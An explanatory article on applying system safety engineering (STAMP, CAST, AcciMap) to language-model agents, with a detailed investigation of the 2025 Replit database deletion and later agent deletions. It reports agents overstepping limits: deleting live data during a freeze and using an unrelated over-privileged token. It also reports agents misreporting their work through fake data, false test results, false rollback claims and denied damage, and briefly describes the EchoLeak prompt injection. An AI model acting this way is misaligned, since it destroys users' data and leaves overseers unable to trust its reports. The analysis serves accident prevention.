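# Systems safety engineering for language-model agents

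## What safety engineers mean by a system, a hazard and an accident

System safety engineering is the branch of engineering concerned with preventing accidents in complex technical systems such as aircraft, chemical plants and weapons. Its practitioners hold that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and surroundings, and that inspecting the parts one at a time cannot establish it. The approach took shape after the Second World War. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, trace its first engineering uses to the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s, which had become too complex for the older method of analysing each component separately and combining the results.

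Language-model agents are a recent candidate for the same treatment. An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions such as reading files, running commands and changing databases, often without anyone checking each step. A safety engineer would want to know whether the model behaves well, but would first ask what it can access and change, and who would notice a mistake.

### How an agent runs

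On its own, a language model turns text into text. The software around it, which gives it tools, memory and permissions, is called the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as the pair A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness.

The model and the harness work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds the context, the text that the model will receive. In Codex, this starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and a set of standing instructions. These are followed by a description of the sandbox (the restricted area in which commands may run), any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder and finally the user's request. The model reads the context and produces more text. If that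 text requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces an answer without a tool call.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its developer documentation. A user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. Claude requests a command that runs the tests, and the harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures. Claude then requests to read the faulty file and its test file. It would request edits and another test run in the same way.

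The model never touches a file or a database itself. Guo and colleagues stress that a proposed tool call is not yet an executed action, because the harness can still check, reject or repair it. The model also keeps nothing from one call to the model to the next except what the harness puts back into the context. Codex, for example, resends the whole conversation every time. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the harness must eventually replace a long conversation with a shorter stand-in, a step engineers call compaction. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear during compaction. A user who types "leave the live database alone" therefore can't count on that instruction still being in the context hours later. The guide advises users to keep lasting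 rules in a separate file.

Besides the model and the harness, an agent system includes memory, credentials, the environment and people. Claude Code saves notes as it works and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them into each new session, so a wrong note can affect later sessions. It can run any command that the user could run in the terminal, so it can presumably also get the passwords and access keys that those commands can find. The environment includes files, which the harness copies before changing and can restore, as well as remote databases and deployments, for which Anthropic notes that no such snapshot exists. People set the permissions, approve or refuse commands, and can interrupt the agent.

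Bolin mentions that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that users connect from outside must enforce their own limits, so someone who tested the sandbox thoroughly and found no fault would still know little about what the agent can do through those tools.

### Losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components that act together to achieve a common goal. The analyst chooses where the system ends. An airline thinks of an airport as check-in counters, ramps and taxiways, while shopkeepers there think of it as shops and customers. For engineering work, Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. A firm that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic cannot retrain it but can decide which credentials and tools to give it, so the firm's analysis will naturally focus on those.

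Safety engineers define a loss as any outcome that the stakeholders will not accept, such as death, injury, property damage, a failed mission or leaked information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. A nuclear power plant illustrates the difference. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers don't control. They do control the release, so the release is the hazard, even when the wind blows out to sea and nobody is harmed.

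The definition rules out two things that people commonly call hazards. The first is a broken part, which can cause a hazard but isn't one itself. An analyst who starts from "brake failure" will overlook the ways a car with working brakes can hit a wall. The second is a state that the system must enter to do its job. An aircraft in flight could crash, for example, but flight is not a hazard because an aircraft has to fly to serve its purpose.

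For an agent, one loss might be the permanent destruction of customer data. A corresponding hazard would be that an agent session can delete the only copy of that data without anyone's approval. Most sessions in that state will end well, but that does not justify leaving the hazard in place. In July 2025, a session on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database. Negating the hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition that the system must meet: no session may delete the only copy of customer data without approval. The constraint does not specify whether a backup, a narrower credential or a human check will enforce it.

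### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines an accident in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) as an event involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss, and safety as the absence of accidents. Reliability is the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, an accident has happened even though the brakes were reliable and worked as specified.

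Her example of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical plant that makes its product day after day while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. A system can also be safe but unreliable. Leveson and Thomas describe old railway semaphores with a weight that dropped the arm to "stop" whenever the control cable broke. A signal with a bad cable would have been unreliable, halting trains for no reason, but it would have been safe. Operators are also unreliable but safe when they avert an accident by departing from the written procedure. Increasing reliability can even reduce safety. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage.

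Reliability is always relative to what somebody has specified, so the chemical plant becomes unreliable as soon as somebody writes "release nothing toxic" into its requirements. Distinguishing reliability from safety is useful because requirements can be wrong or incomplete. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that most losses related to software come from errors in the requirements, where the designers made a wrong assumption about the system's surroundings or left out a state that the system could get into.

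An agent's success rate on a set of test tasks is a reliability figure in this sense. If an agent completes 95 tasks out of 100, a buyer cannot tell from that number what the agent deleted along the way, or whether the other five tasks ended in a harmless error message or a ruined account.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Leveson and Thomas describe a day when Washington State's car ferries came to a standstill because rental cars could not drive off after arriving in port. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as every parked car does on a ferry. The cars were stuck even though none of their components had failed.

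Safety engineers call the resulting blockage emergent because it arose from the way the parts fitted together, and inspecting the device alone would not have revealed it. In *An STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson counts safety itself as an emergent property. Somebody who examines every valve, pipe and wire of a nuclear plant separately cannot tell whether the plant will release radioactive material, because that depends on how the parts connect. She allows that single parts have some safety properties of their own, such as a sharp edge that can cut someone. Emergent properties can also be predictable. Gridlock, another of her examples, is an emergent property of a road network even when traffic engineers predict it accurately.

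Machine-learning researchers use "emergent" differently. The "emergent abilities" of large language models are skills that small models lack and larger ones have, such as multi-digit arithmetic. Such an ability belongs to a single component, and a researcher can measure it by testing the model alone. An emergent hazard needs at least two components and may involve a mediocre model. Even so, a change inside the model can create a hazard in the system that nobody would find by examining the model alone. For example, permission to run shell commands may be nearly harmless when the model can barely chain two commands together, but hazardous when it can chain fifty.

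### From falling dominoes to drifting organisations

Every method of preventing accidents depends on some idea of how they happen. The oldest formal one, Heinrich's domino model of 1931, describes an accident as a chain of events, each of which causes the next. For example, moisture gets into a steel tank, the steel corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure somebody nearby. Engineers who use this model try to break the chain by coating the steel, making it thicker, or putting up a screen to catch the fragments. Leveson agrees that this works well for simple physical failures.

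It is hard to decide where the chain of events leading to an accident begins. In 1994 American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over the no-fly zone in Iraq. The official report listed among the events that the helicopter pilots had not switched to the required radio frequency, which makes them look partly to blame. According to an independent account that *Engineering a Safer World* cites, their commander had made an exception to the rule, and the pilots were following orders. Adding the commander's exception to the chain reverses the judgment of the pilots. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained that so many chains stop at an operator because it is hard to trace causes back through a human being. Tracing them back through a language model is hardly easier, and an investigation could just as conveniently stop at "the model issued the command".

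Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who had studied the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot follow at the time, which he called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. Small failures, each tolerable alone, then combine to cause an accident. Unlike the chain of events, this theory explains why adding a safety device can make matters worse, since the device is one more part that interacts with the others. An agent with broad credentials and a shell seems to have both properties, because almost any command may follow any other and a destructive one takes effect in seconds.

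Perrow's theory gives designers little guidance, though. He uses it to sort technologies into those that society can live with and those it should perhaps give up. But an engineer can change the properties on which Perrow based his prediction, for example by replacing a dangerous chemical with a harmless one or by slowing a process down enough for people to intervene.

The British psychologist James Reason published a more hopeful model in 1990. It compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up to leave a path through every slice. The model shows why a single slip seldom causes a disaster. It also draws attention beyond the last person to touch the controls, because common versions label the slices with supervision and organisational influences as well as unsafe acts.

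Leveson objects in *An STPA Primer* that the holes in Reason's slices line up by chance only if the slices are independent, and in real organisations they rarely are. She points to Bhopal, the Indian pesticide plant whose gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. The vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration and alarms all failed to work that night. These failures shared a cause, because the company had been saving money by cutting maintenance, hiring less qualified staff and switching off the refrigeration. An audit two years earlier had noted many of the problems. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Leveson reads Reason harshly, since he wrote at length about failures that managers build into an organisation long before an accident, but her objection to the picture still holds and also applies to agents. A second language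 model that reviews the first one's tool calls is a separate slice only to the extent that the same misleading text won't fool both.

Rasmussen's 1997 account adds change over time, which the Swiss cheese model leaves out. He argued that people at work constantly adjust what they do to save money and effort. Each adjustment makes sense locally, but together they move the organisation towards the boundary of safe operation. Nobody can see that boundary clearly, so an accident may be the first sign that the organisation has crossed it.

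He used these terms to analyse the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge, Belgium, which killed 193 people. The ship had left harbour with its bow doors open. The man responsible for closing them was asleep in his cabin. The first officer normally stayed on deck until they were shut, but had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as officers on the ship commonly did. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. Because the loading ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit this type of ship, the crew had filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The people who planned the harbour, the ship, the cargo and the timetable had each made reasonable decisions given what they knew. A few years earlier, a sister ship had made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived without incident, and experiences like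 that make a drifting organisation feel safe.

Coding agents give their users similar opportunities. Claude Code lets a user exempt particular commands from approval, and each exemption saves a little time. An engineer applying Rasmussen's account would watch how the exemptions add up over months. The account is less useful for a new design, where the engineer needs to know which protection is missing before anyone has started to drift.

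### STAMP: safety as a problem of control

Leveson developed her own model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in the 2000s to address that need. STAMP treats an accident as the result of inadequate control over a system's behaviour. Control can fail because parts break or because parts that work perfectly interact badly.

Suppose a thermostat controls the heating in a frail old man's bedroom, where the temperature must never fall below 18 degrees. That requirement is the safety constraint. The thermostat is the controller, and its control actions are switching the boiler on and off. A wall sensor provides feedback, which the thermostat uses to maintain its process model. A process model is a controller's representation of the thing it controls, and here it is one stored number representing the room's temperature. When that number drops below the set point, the thermostat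 switches the boiler on.

Now somebody puts a reading lamp under the sensor. The sensor correctly measures the warm air above the lamp, the stored number climbs to 23, and the boiler stays off, as designed. The room goes cold because the process model no longer matches the room's actual temperature. No part has failed, and a technician who tests each of them will find nothing to repair.

Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in much the same way. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were supposed to signal contact with the ground so that the software could shut down the descent engines at once. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals, which engineers could have expected but the software requirements did not mention. The software treated these signals as a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.

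Controllers can also have controllers above them. A relative sets the old man's thermostat, a landlord has the boiler serviced, and a building code specifies what the landlord must provide. Leveson uses "control" broadly to cover all of these, as well as insurance, professional culture and self-interest. At each level, the controller depends on feedback from below. In this scheme, the missing indicator light in the *Herald*'s wheelhouse and the lack of consequences after the Bhopal audit are the same type of fault.

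In an agent system, the model plays the role of the thermostat. Its control actions are tool calls, its feedback is their output, and its process model depends on what is in the context. Some harnesses already help keep the process model up to date. Claude Code adds a note to the context when a file that Claude has read changes on disk, and Codex appends a message when the working folder or permissions change during a conversation. Compaction makes the process model less complete when it drops a detail that still matters.

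STAMP has drawbacks. Leveson measures risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures, so anyone who must compare two designs or report a figure to an insurer has to rely on a judgement instead of a familiar number. STAMP is also hard to prove wrong, because it treats every cause of every accident as inadequate control. It therefore has to be judged by whether analysts who use it find dangers that others miss. Leveson and Thomas claim that they do, in every comparison so far with the older methods. But they are promoting their own method, and Leveson wrote in 2026 that scientific evaluations were only beginning.

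One of the premises also fits language models badly. Leveson holds that software causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a place where that is unsafe, rather than by failing as a valve does. This is a fair description of the software in a thermostat or a lander, but no developer wrote the rule by which a language model picks its next command, and the same context can yield different commands on different runs. Human operators have always been controllers of roughly this kind, and STAMP examines what they believed and what feedback they had. The same approach will explain some of what an agent does. But a model may still issue the wrong command after receiving accurate feedback and a clear instruction, and then the engineer has to study how its training disposes it to behave.

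## Investigating an agent accident: the Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building a web app on Replit, an online platform where an agent writes, tests and publishes software from descriptions in ordinary language. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, and the app's database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. About nine days in, the data disappeared. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and destroyed the data against his orders, and much of the press coverage repeated this explanation.

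An investigator following Leveson would treat the agent's statement as one piece of evidence among several. Her accident investigation method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), applies STAMP to past losses. The investigator first establishes the loss, the hazard and the order of events, without assigning blame, and then draws the control structure as it was at the time. For each controller, the investigator asks what it was responsible for, what it did, what it assumed about the thing it controlled, and why its action seemed reasonable in the circumstances. The next step is to look for weaknesses that affect several controllers, such as poor communication or a gradual change that nobody tracked, and to turn the findings into recommendations. Much of the work goes into explaining why an action seemed reasonable. Leveson assumes that people rarely set out to cause an accident,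 so an answer like "he was careless" suggests to her that the investigation has stopped too early.

### What happened, and what nobody has published

Most of the public information comes from Lemkin, who posted on X as he worked. The most useful day-by-day account is The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). On 17 July Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that it had been covering up bugs all day with fake data and reports, and had misreported a unit test (an automatic check on one piece of code). In a later video he mentioned a database of 4,000 fictional people. He reported the deletion only after the complaints about fake data.

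In Lemkin's own posts, the invented data came before the deletion and concealed bugs. The AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives a different account. The machine-written summary in its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the fabricated data as an attempt to cover up the deletion.

The deletion happened during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin had declared the freeze in words. The project's standing instructions, in a file named replit.md, also required the agent to make no changes without permission and to show every proposed change first, according to *Artificial intelligence*, an article on the German technology news site heise online. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, published by Lemkin's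 company, SaaStr, reports eleven warnings in capital letters among his instructions about the freeze. In The Register, though, the remark about eleven warnings follows the complaint about fictional people, so it isn't certain what he was warning the agent against.

The agent's account of the deletion is inconsistent. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* transcribes the screenshots. The agent first reported that the database "appears empty" and that something had cleared the data since Lemkin last logged in. It later wrote that it had run a command called db:push because it panicked on finding the database empty and because the database toolkit Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". But if the database was already empty, that command didn't empty it. Drizzle's push command normally updates a database's structure to match the code, so a report of no changes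 would suggest that it altered nothing. An earlier command may have deleted the data, and nobody outside Replit seems to know which one.

There is better evidence that the agent did delete the data, whatever command it used. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on 20 July that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", in a post reproduced by NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. (A production database is the live one that real users depend on.) He called this unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened, but Replit does not appear to have published one. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

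Replit has a rollback feature that returns a project to an earlier checkpoint. The agent falsely claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rollback did not cover databases anyway. Lemkin then found that rollback worked. The Register dates his post about this to 19 July and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* to 18 July, perhaps because of time zones. Sources also disagree on who restored the data. The business magazine Fortune credits Lemkin, working "manually", while a Fast Company article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The OECD entry still lists permanent data loss, although the data was restored.

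According to heise online, Lemkin told his followers that the data were real but the app was a demo, and he estimated the loss at around 100 hours of work. The Stack considered the term "production" somewhat overstated. An investigator would still treat the case as serious, because any app on the platform that stored customers' data in the same way faced the same hazard.

### The control structure

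Nobody outside Replit has seen how its harness worked in July 2025, so the harness and platform rows in this reconstruction are partly inferred.

| Controller | What it controlled | Its means of control | Its feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit (the company) | The design of the harness and the platform | Default settings, documentation, updates | Complaints and usage figures, presumably |
| Lemkin | The model's work | Chat messages, rules in replit.md, rollback | The agent's messages and the app on his screen |
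| Model | The app's code and data | Requests for tool calls | Tool output and the rest of its context |
| Harness | The running of tool calls | Running or refusing a request | The request itself and the tool's response |
| Platform | The stored data and its checkpoints | Credentials, checkpoints, restoring a version | Requests from the harness and from users |

In this structure, Lemkin's orders reached the database only through the model, which was also the source of much of what he knew about the database. He could check the app himself, but he relied on the agent to tell him whether a test had passed, why the data was gone and whether he could recover it.

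**Lemkin** was responsible for deciding what the agent was allowed to do and when it should stop. He believed that preview and live data were separate. As SaaStr's account put it, "We never thought preview and dev databases would be ... the same single database." His belief was reasonable for someone in his position, because software companies normally separate the two and Replit advertised itself as the safest place for vibe coding, with testimonials from customers who had no coding skills. By the eighth day, however, he had seen warning signs. The agent had made "rogue changes" and invented data, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. But the platform had no mode that let him discuss plans with the agent while preventing it from changing anything, so if he wanted to keep working on the design during the freeze, he had to use an agent that could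 still run commands.

**The model** was responsible for carrying out Lemkin's instructions and reporting truthfully on its work. It issued at least one destructive command during the freeze and later gave him a false account of rollback. For an investigator, its process model is whatever its context and training led it to treat as true, and the only direct evidence of that is in logs that nobody has released. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. This would explain the false account, since the agent was answering a question about a feature that it could not look up and that many databases lack. Masad's phrase "in development" suggests that the agent was doing development work when it deleted the database. In that kind of work, clearing a database and starting again is routine, and it is harmless as long as the data are test data.

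**The harness** determined which of the model's requests to run. As far as anyone can tell, the harness's process model contained a valid credential for the database and nothing about a freeze. The harness passed the freeze to the model as text, just as it passed on a request to change the colour of a button. SaaStr believes no one could have enforced a real freeze on Replit at the time. The design makes sense for a product whose appeal was speed. On 12 July, Lemkin had praised the product for building, testing and publishing "in one seamless flow".

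**The platform** was responsible for keeping the stored data intact and recoverable. It failed to keep the agent away from live records because it used a single copy of the data for both development and live use. It did keep checkpoints, from which the data was recovered. Before the accident, Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, had described how a Replit user could restore an earlier version of both code and data.

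Replit, the company, was responsible for the defaults. A spokesperson told The Cyber Express (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025) that separating the two databases had always been possible but "required manual configuration by the developer". Yet Replit was selling to people who were not developers and could hardly be expected to know about this step. Lemkin remarked afterwards that the company had existed for a decade but its vibe-coding version for nine months. A single shared database is simpler and does little harm when most projects are prototypes without real customers. The potential harm grows once some of them go live, and the structure seems to have included no way for Replit to learn when a given project had done so.

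The freeze, the rule about asking permission and Lemkin's understanding of his own database all depended on the model following instructions and reporting accurately. These three apparent safeguards therefore shared a single point of failure, and the complaints of 18 July about fake data had already shown that the model was unreliable.

### Recommendations, and whether Replit's changes meet them

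Replit responded by addressing several of these weaknesses. It began to separate development and production databases automatically, gave the agent access to its documentation, improved the restore function, and announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss a project but not change it. SaaStr welcomed most of these changes but noted that a planning mode still isn't a code freeze.

The control structure is also useful for checking the fixes. The spokesperson claimed that the agent "cannot modify production data under any circumstance". According to Replit's 2026 documentation page *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the production database. However, it can change the structure of the development database, including by deleting columns or tables, and Replit applies those changes to the production database when the user publishes the app. An unwanted deletion could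 therefore still reach live data if the user publishes without noticing it. A CAST report would recommend a check at that point, if Replit doesn't already have one.

Replit has also changed how recovery works. According to its *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves databases unchanged by default, and users must restore a production database through a separate procedure. In July 2025, the agent falsely claimed that rollback would not bring the data back. That claim is now roughly true for production databases, so users who learned from the case to rely on rollback would be misinformed.

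### "The agent disobeyed"

The agent probably disobeyed a rule Lemkin had written down, which is the popular explanation of the accident. But disobedience doesn't explain why a single command could reach live data, why Lemkin believed for a while that the data were gone for good, or how they were recovered. Treating it as the whole problem also leads to poor remedies, such as giving the agent clearer orders. Lemkin had already tried capital letters. On 20 July, after the agent's apology, he declared another freeze, and the agent broke that one too. By his account, this happened seconds after he had posted that there was no way to enforce a freeze.

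Still, the model's conduct also needs explaining, and CAST has no special technique for that. Another model might have respected the file. heise online mentions that Lemkin had apparently switched from Claude Opus 4 to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for reasons of cost and performance. If the switch came shortly before the trouble, an investigator would want to run both models many times on the same context and compare their behavior. An investigator using CAST can identify this question, but answering it requires experiments with the original context, which is not public.

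### Hindsight, and the value of an apology

Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them, not always truthfully, how it had ended. They rated the ending they had been told as more likely than other readers did, even though he had asked them to judge as if they didn't know it.

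The Stack's hint that Lemkin had failed to read the manual comes close to hindsight bias. Replit's quick-start guide did mention that a rollback would undo database changes, but that sentence stands out to a reader who already knows that rollback worked. On the day, Lemkin had been using the agent to operate the platform for over a week, and it had told him definitely that rollback would not work. He later told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the answer, though "the same things would have happened" up to that point. Investigators ask why each action seemed reasonable so that they reconstruct what the person could see at the time. They should be just as careful about the warnings of 18 July, which look like a prelude now because the deletion followed. Many users have watched an agent invent test data and lost nothing.

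The agent's apology is also hard to use as evidence of why it deleted the database. A human who says "I panicked" may be mistaken or lying but at least remembers the event, whereas a language model has no such memory. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the model generated a plausible account from the transcript, which was its only record of why it had chosen the command.

The questions influenced the answers too. Lemkin asked, as Tom's Hardware quotes him, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and supplied a list of its offences. Later, at his request, it scored the damage at 95 out of 100. Models tend to accept the premise of a question, and text about serious mistakes made by people contains a great deal of panic and remorse. The confession was also wrong on a point that anyone can check. The agent wrote that it had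 destroyed "months of work", whereas SaaStr's own account describes nine days of building. (The contacts themselves may have taken longer to collect.)

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), who develop a database tool, tested how far to trust agents' reports of damage. They gave small open-weight models ordinary database chores in a test system and compared each model's final report with what had happened to the data. At least one damaging trial in five ended without a usable report, usually because the agent had already used up its allotted turns. Of the reports that the agents did write, at least 4 per cent missed or denied the damage. The models were much weaker than the ones Lemkin used, so these rates may not apply to those models.

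The individual cases are more instructive than the rates. On one of the database systems, production data sat in database 0, where every connection starts, and staging data (the copy for testing) in database 1. Several times, a model that was supposed to clear staging ran the command without switching databases, wiped production, and then reported that it had cleared database 1. A simpler explanation than a cover-up is that the model treated itself as connected to database 1 throughout, so the same faulty process model produced both the damage and the false report. The Replit agent's claim about rollback could have arisen in a similar way. Saying that the agent lied assumes that it represented the truth and chose to say something else, and no public evidence in the Replit case establishes that.

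### Drawing the case as an AcciMap

Rasmussen devised AcciMap, an older method related to CAST, as part of his work on drifting organisations. The analyst divides the page into levels, usually with government at the top, then regulators, company management, technical management, the actions of people at work, and finally equipment and surroundings. She places each decision or event that contributed to the accident at its level and draws arrows from causes to effects.

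An AcciMap of the Replit case would show the deletion near the bottom, with arrows leading to it from the agent's command and from the shared database. Another arrow would lead from competition among vibe-coding companies to Replit's decision to leave database separation to users, and from that decision to the shared database. The top levels would be nearly empty.

The boxes in an AcciMap show things that happened and how they influenced each other, while those in a CAST diagram show controllers that exist whether or not there is an accident, with the commands and feedback that pass between them. An AcciMap is quicker to draw and to explain to a board of directors, and it can include influences such as commercial pressure that don't fit neatly into a command or a report. But the analyst has to think of anything missing herself. In CAST she goes through every link and asks what feedback the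 controller had, so she can hardly overlook that the harness had no record of the freeze. This is a good reason to prefer CAST for agent systems, where missing links are often the main finding, although drawing the control structure requires more knowledge of the software than the public usually has.

### Two later deletions

In February 2026, a coding agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services according to written descriptions and records what exists in a "state file". The agent ran Terraform's destroy command against an out-of-date state file, which deleted the production database on Amazon's cloud and its automatic snapshots. The owner got the data back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

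In April 2026 an agent at a company called PocketOS was working on a task in the staging environment when its credentials didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file. The token had broader permissions than it needed, and the agent used it to delete the storage volume that held both the production database and its backups. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data from its own backups and changed its interface so that deletions take effect after a delay.

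Kaya and colleagues, who summarise both cases, note that the agent's instructions did not stop it in any of the three accidents, and that a layer the agent could not reach saved the data each time. However, the missing constraints differed, and classing all three accidents as "rogue agent" would hide differences that a designer needs to know. Replit lacked a boundary between development and live data. PocketOS had such a boundary on paper, but the agent could read a file containing a key to the live side. At DataTalks.Club, Terraform's record of the infrastructure no longer matched reality, and nothing compared the two before a destructive command. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club also lacked a constraint to prevent anyone who can delete a database from deleting its backups at the same time, which would have made the deletions much less frightening.

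In two of the three cases, the customer's own backups were lost along with the database, but the supplier had another copy. The owners were lucky, because a customer can't see how long a supplier keeps such copies and may not learn they exist until after a disaster.

### A television season and its headline

In October 2026, news spread that an AI agent had wiped the finished season of the Swedish edition of the competition show *The Challenge* weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware ran the story under the headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The claim came from unnamed sources who told the newspaper Aftonbladet that someone had given an agent access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor", and its programme director denied that an AI agent had acted independently.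 The backup system had also failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage.

TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, so outsiders can't tell which version is right. Both could be partly right, if an employee told an agent to tidy a folder and the agent did so. "The human factor" is hardly a better explanation than "the AI did it", because each identifies only the last controller before the loss. Neither explains why a single command could delete the only copy of months of editing, or why nobody had found out earlier that the backups didn't work.

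Cases like this one also affect the statistics, because public databases of AI incidents draw heavily on news articles. Someone who counts headlines will count the Swedish season as a case of a destructive agent. If they rely on the OECD's entry, they will also record Lemkin's data as permanently lost.

### The records an investigator needs

Better data would have to come from the companies that run the agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what those companies should keep and sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across uses, such as its training, system prompt and harness. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion and include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are flaws visible in the agent's behaviour, and they can occur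 in observing, understanding, deciding or carrying out an action. The term "cognitive" is used here to classify behaviour and does not imply that an agent has a humanlike mind.

They then match these causes to records: logs of all inputs and outputs of the model and the other components, documentation of the system and its versions, and details of the tools. These records would help settle most of the open questions in the Replit case.

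| Open question | Record that would help to answer it | Type of factor |
|---|---|---|
| Which command emptied the database? | Tool logs with times, and the state of the data before and after | Contextual |
| Was the freeze rule in the model's context at that moment? | The complete input to the model, and the harness logs | System |
| Did the model overlook the rule, or take it into account and go ahead? | The reasoning the model wrote before the command | Cognitive |
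| Had the model or the harness changed recently? | Version numbers, settings and change logs | System |
| Could the agent look up how rollback worked? | The tool documentation supplied to it | Contextual |

The remedy depends on whether the model overlooked the rule. If the rule had dropped out of the context, the engineers should repair the harness. If the rule was still in the context and the model issued the command anyway, they should examine its training or stop relying on it to obey. Ezell and colleagues faced the same uncertainty about EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. They could not determine from public information whether the model mistook the hidden text for a legitimate request or recognised it as malicious and complied.

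The reasoning a model wrote before it acted is better evidence than an apology it produced afterwards, because Lemkin's accusations could not have influenced that reasoning. However, Ezell and colleagues caution that such text does not always reflect the process that led to the action. An investigator can test an explanation more firmly by reconstructing the incident with the same model version, settings and context, then removing one element at a time to see whether the model still produces the destructive command.

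An investigation like this depends on someone having kept the records, which often contain private information. When the paper was written, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. The paper suggests keeping logs longer where an accident would be more likely or more severe, such as when an agent can buy things through someone's accounts. The same reasoning seems to apply when an agent has access to a live database.

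The framework covers the agent and its immediate surroundings much better than the company behind them. It covers excessive access to tools, but not why Replit left it to customers to separate their databases. To learn that, an investigator would need design documents and, above all, old support tickets. If other users had already reported emptied databases, Replit had feedback that the default of a shared database was dangerous, and the investigation would have to find out where in the company that feedback stopped.

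## Hazards that arise only from interactions, and the evidence for them

Replit's database was hazardous only because development work and the public app shared it. Safety engineers call interaction hazards like this one emergent. Reports about language-model agents include at least five overlapping kinds, so a single accident may belong to several.

### Five kinds of interaction hazard

Two tools that are safe on their own can do damage when used in sequence. On a Mac, iCloud can move a file's contents to Apple's servers and leave an empty placeholder on the disk. In 2026 a user of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, reported that it had reorganised a folder of such files by copying them and then deleting the originals, a common way to move files. But the agent had copied empty placeholders, so the deletion destroyed the documents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events*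 (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the case offline and ran two commercial coding agents on it, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both lost the files in all three attempts. The placeholders even had the right checksum, a short code that programs compare to confirm a copy matches its original. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes a hostile version, in which someone splits a forbidden request into steps that each look innocent.

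A test environment can also share resources, such as a database, with the live system. Many test suites clear the database before each run. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit case, the project's files include a note that the tests and the live site use the same database. The user asks the agent to fix a broken search. If the agent makes the fix and then runs the tests to check its work, the tests delete all 1,206 executives' records. The reconstruction shows only one way the real deletion could have happened.

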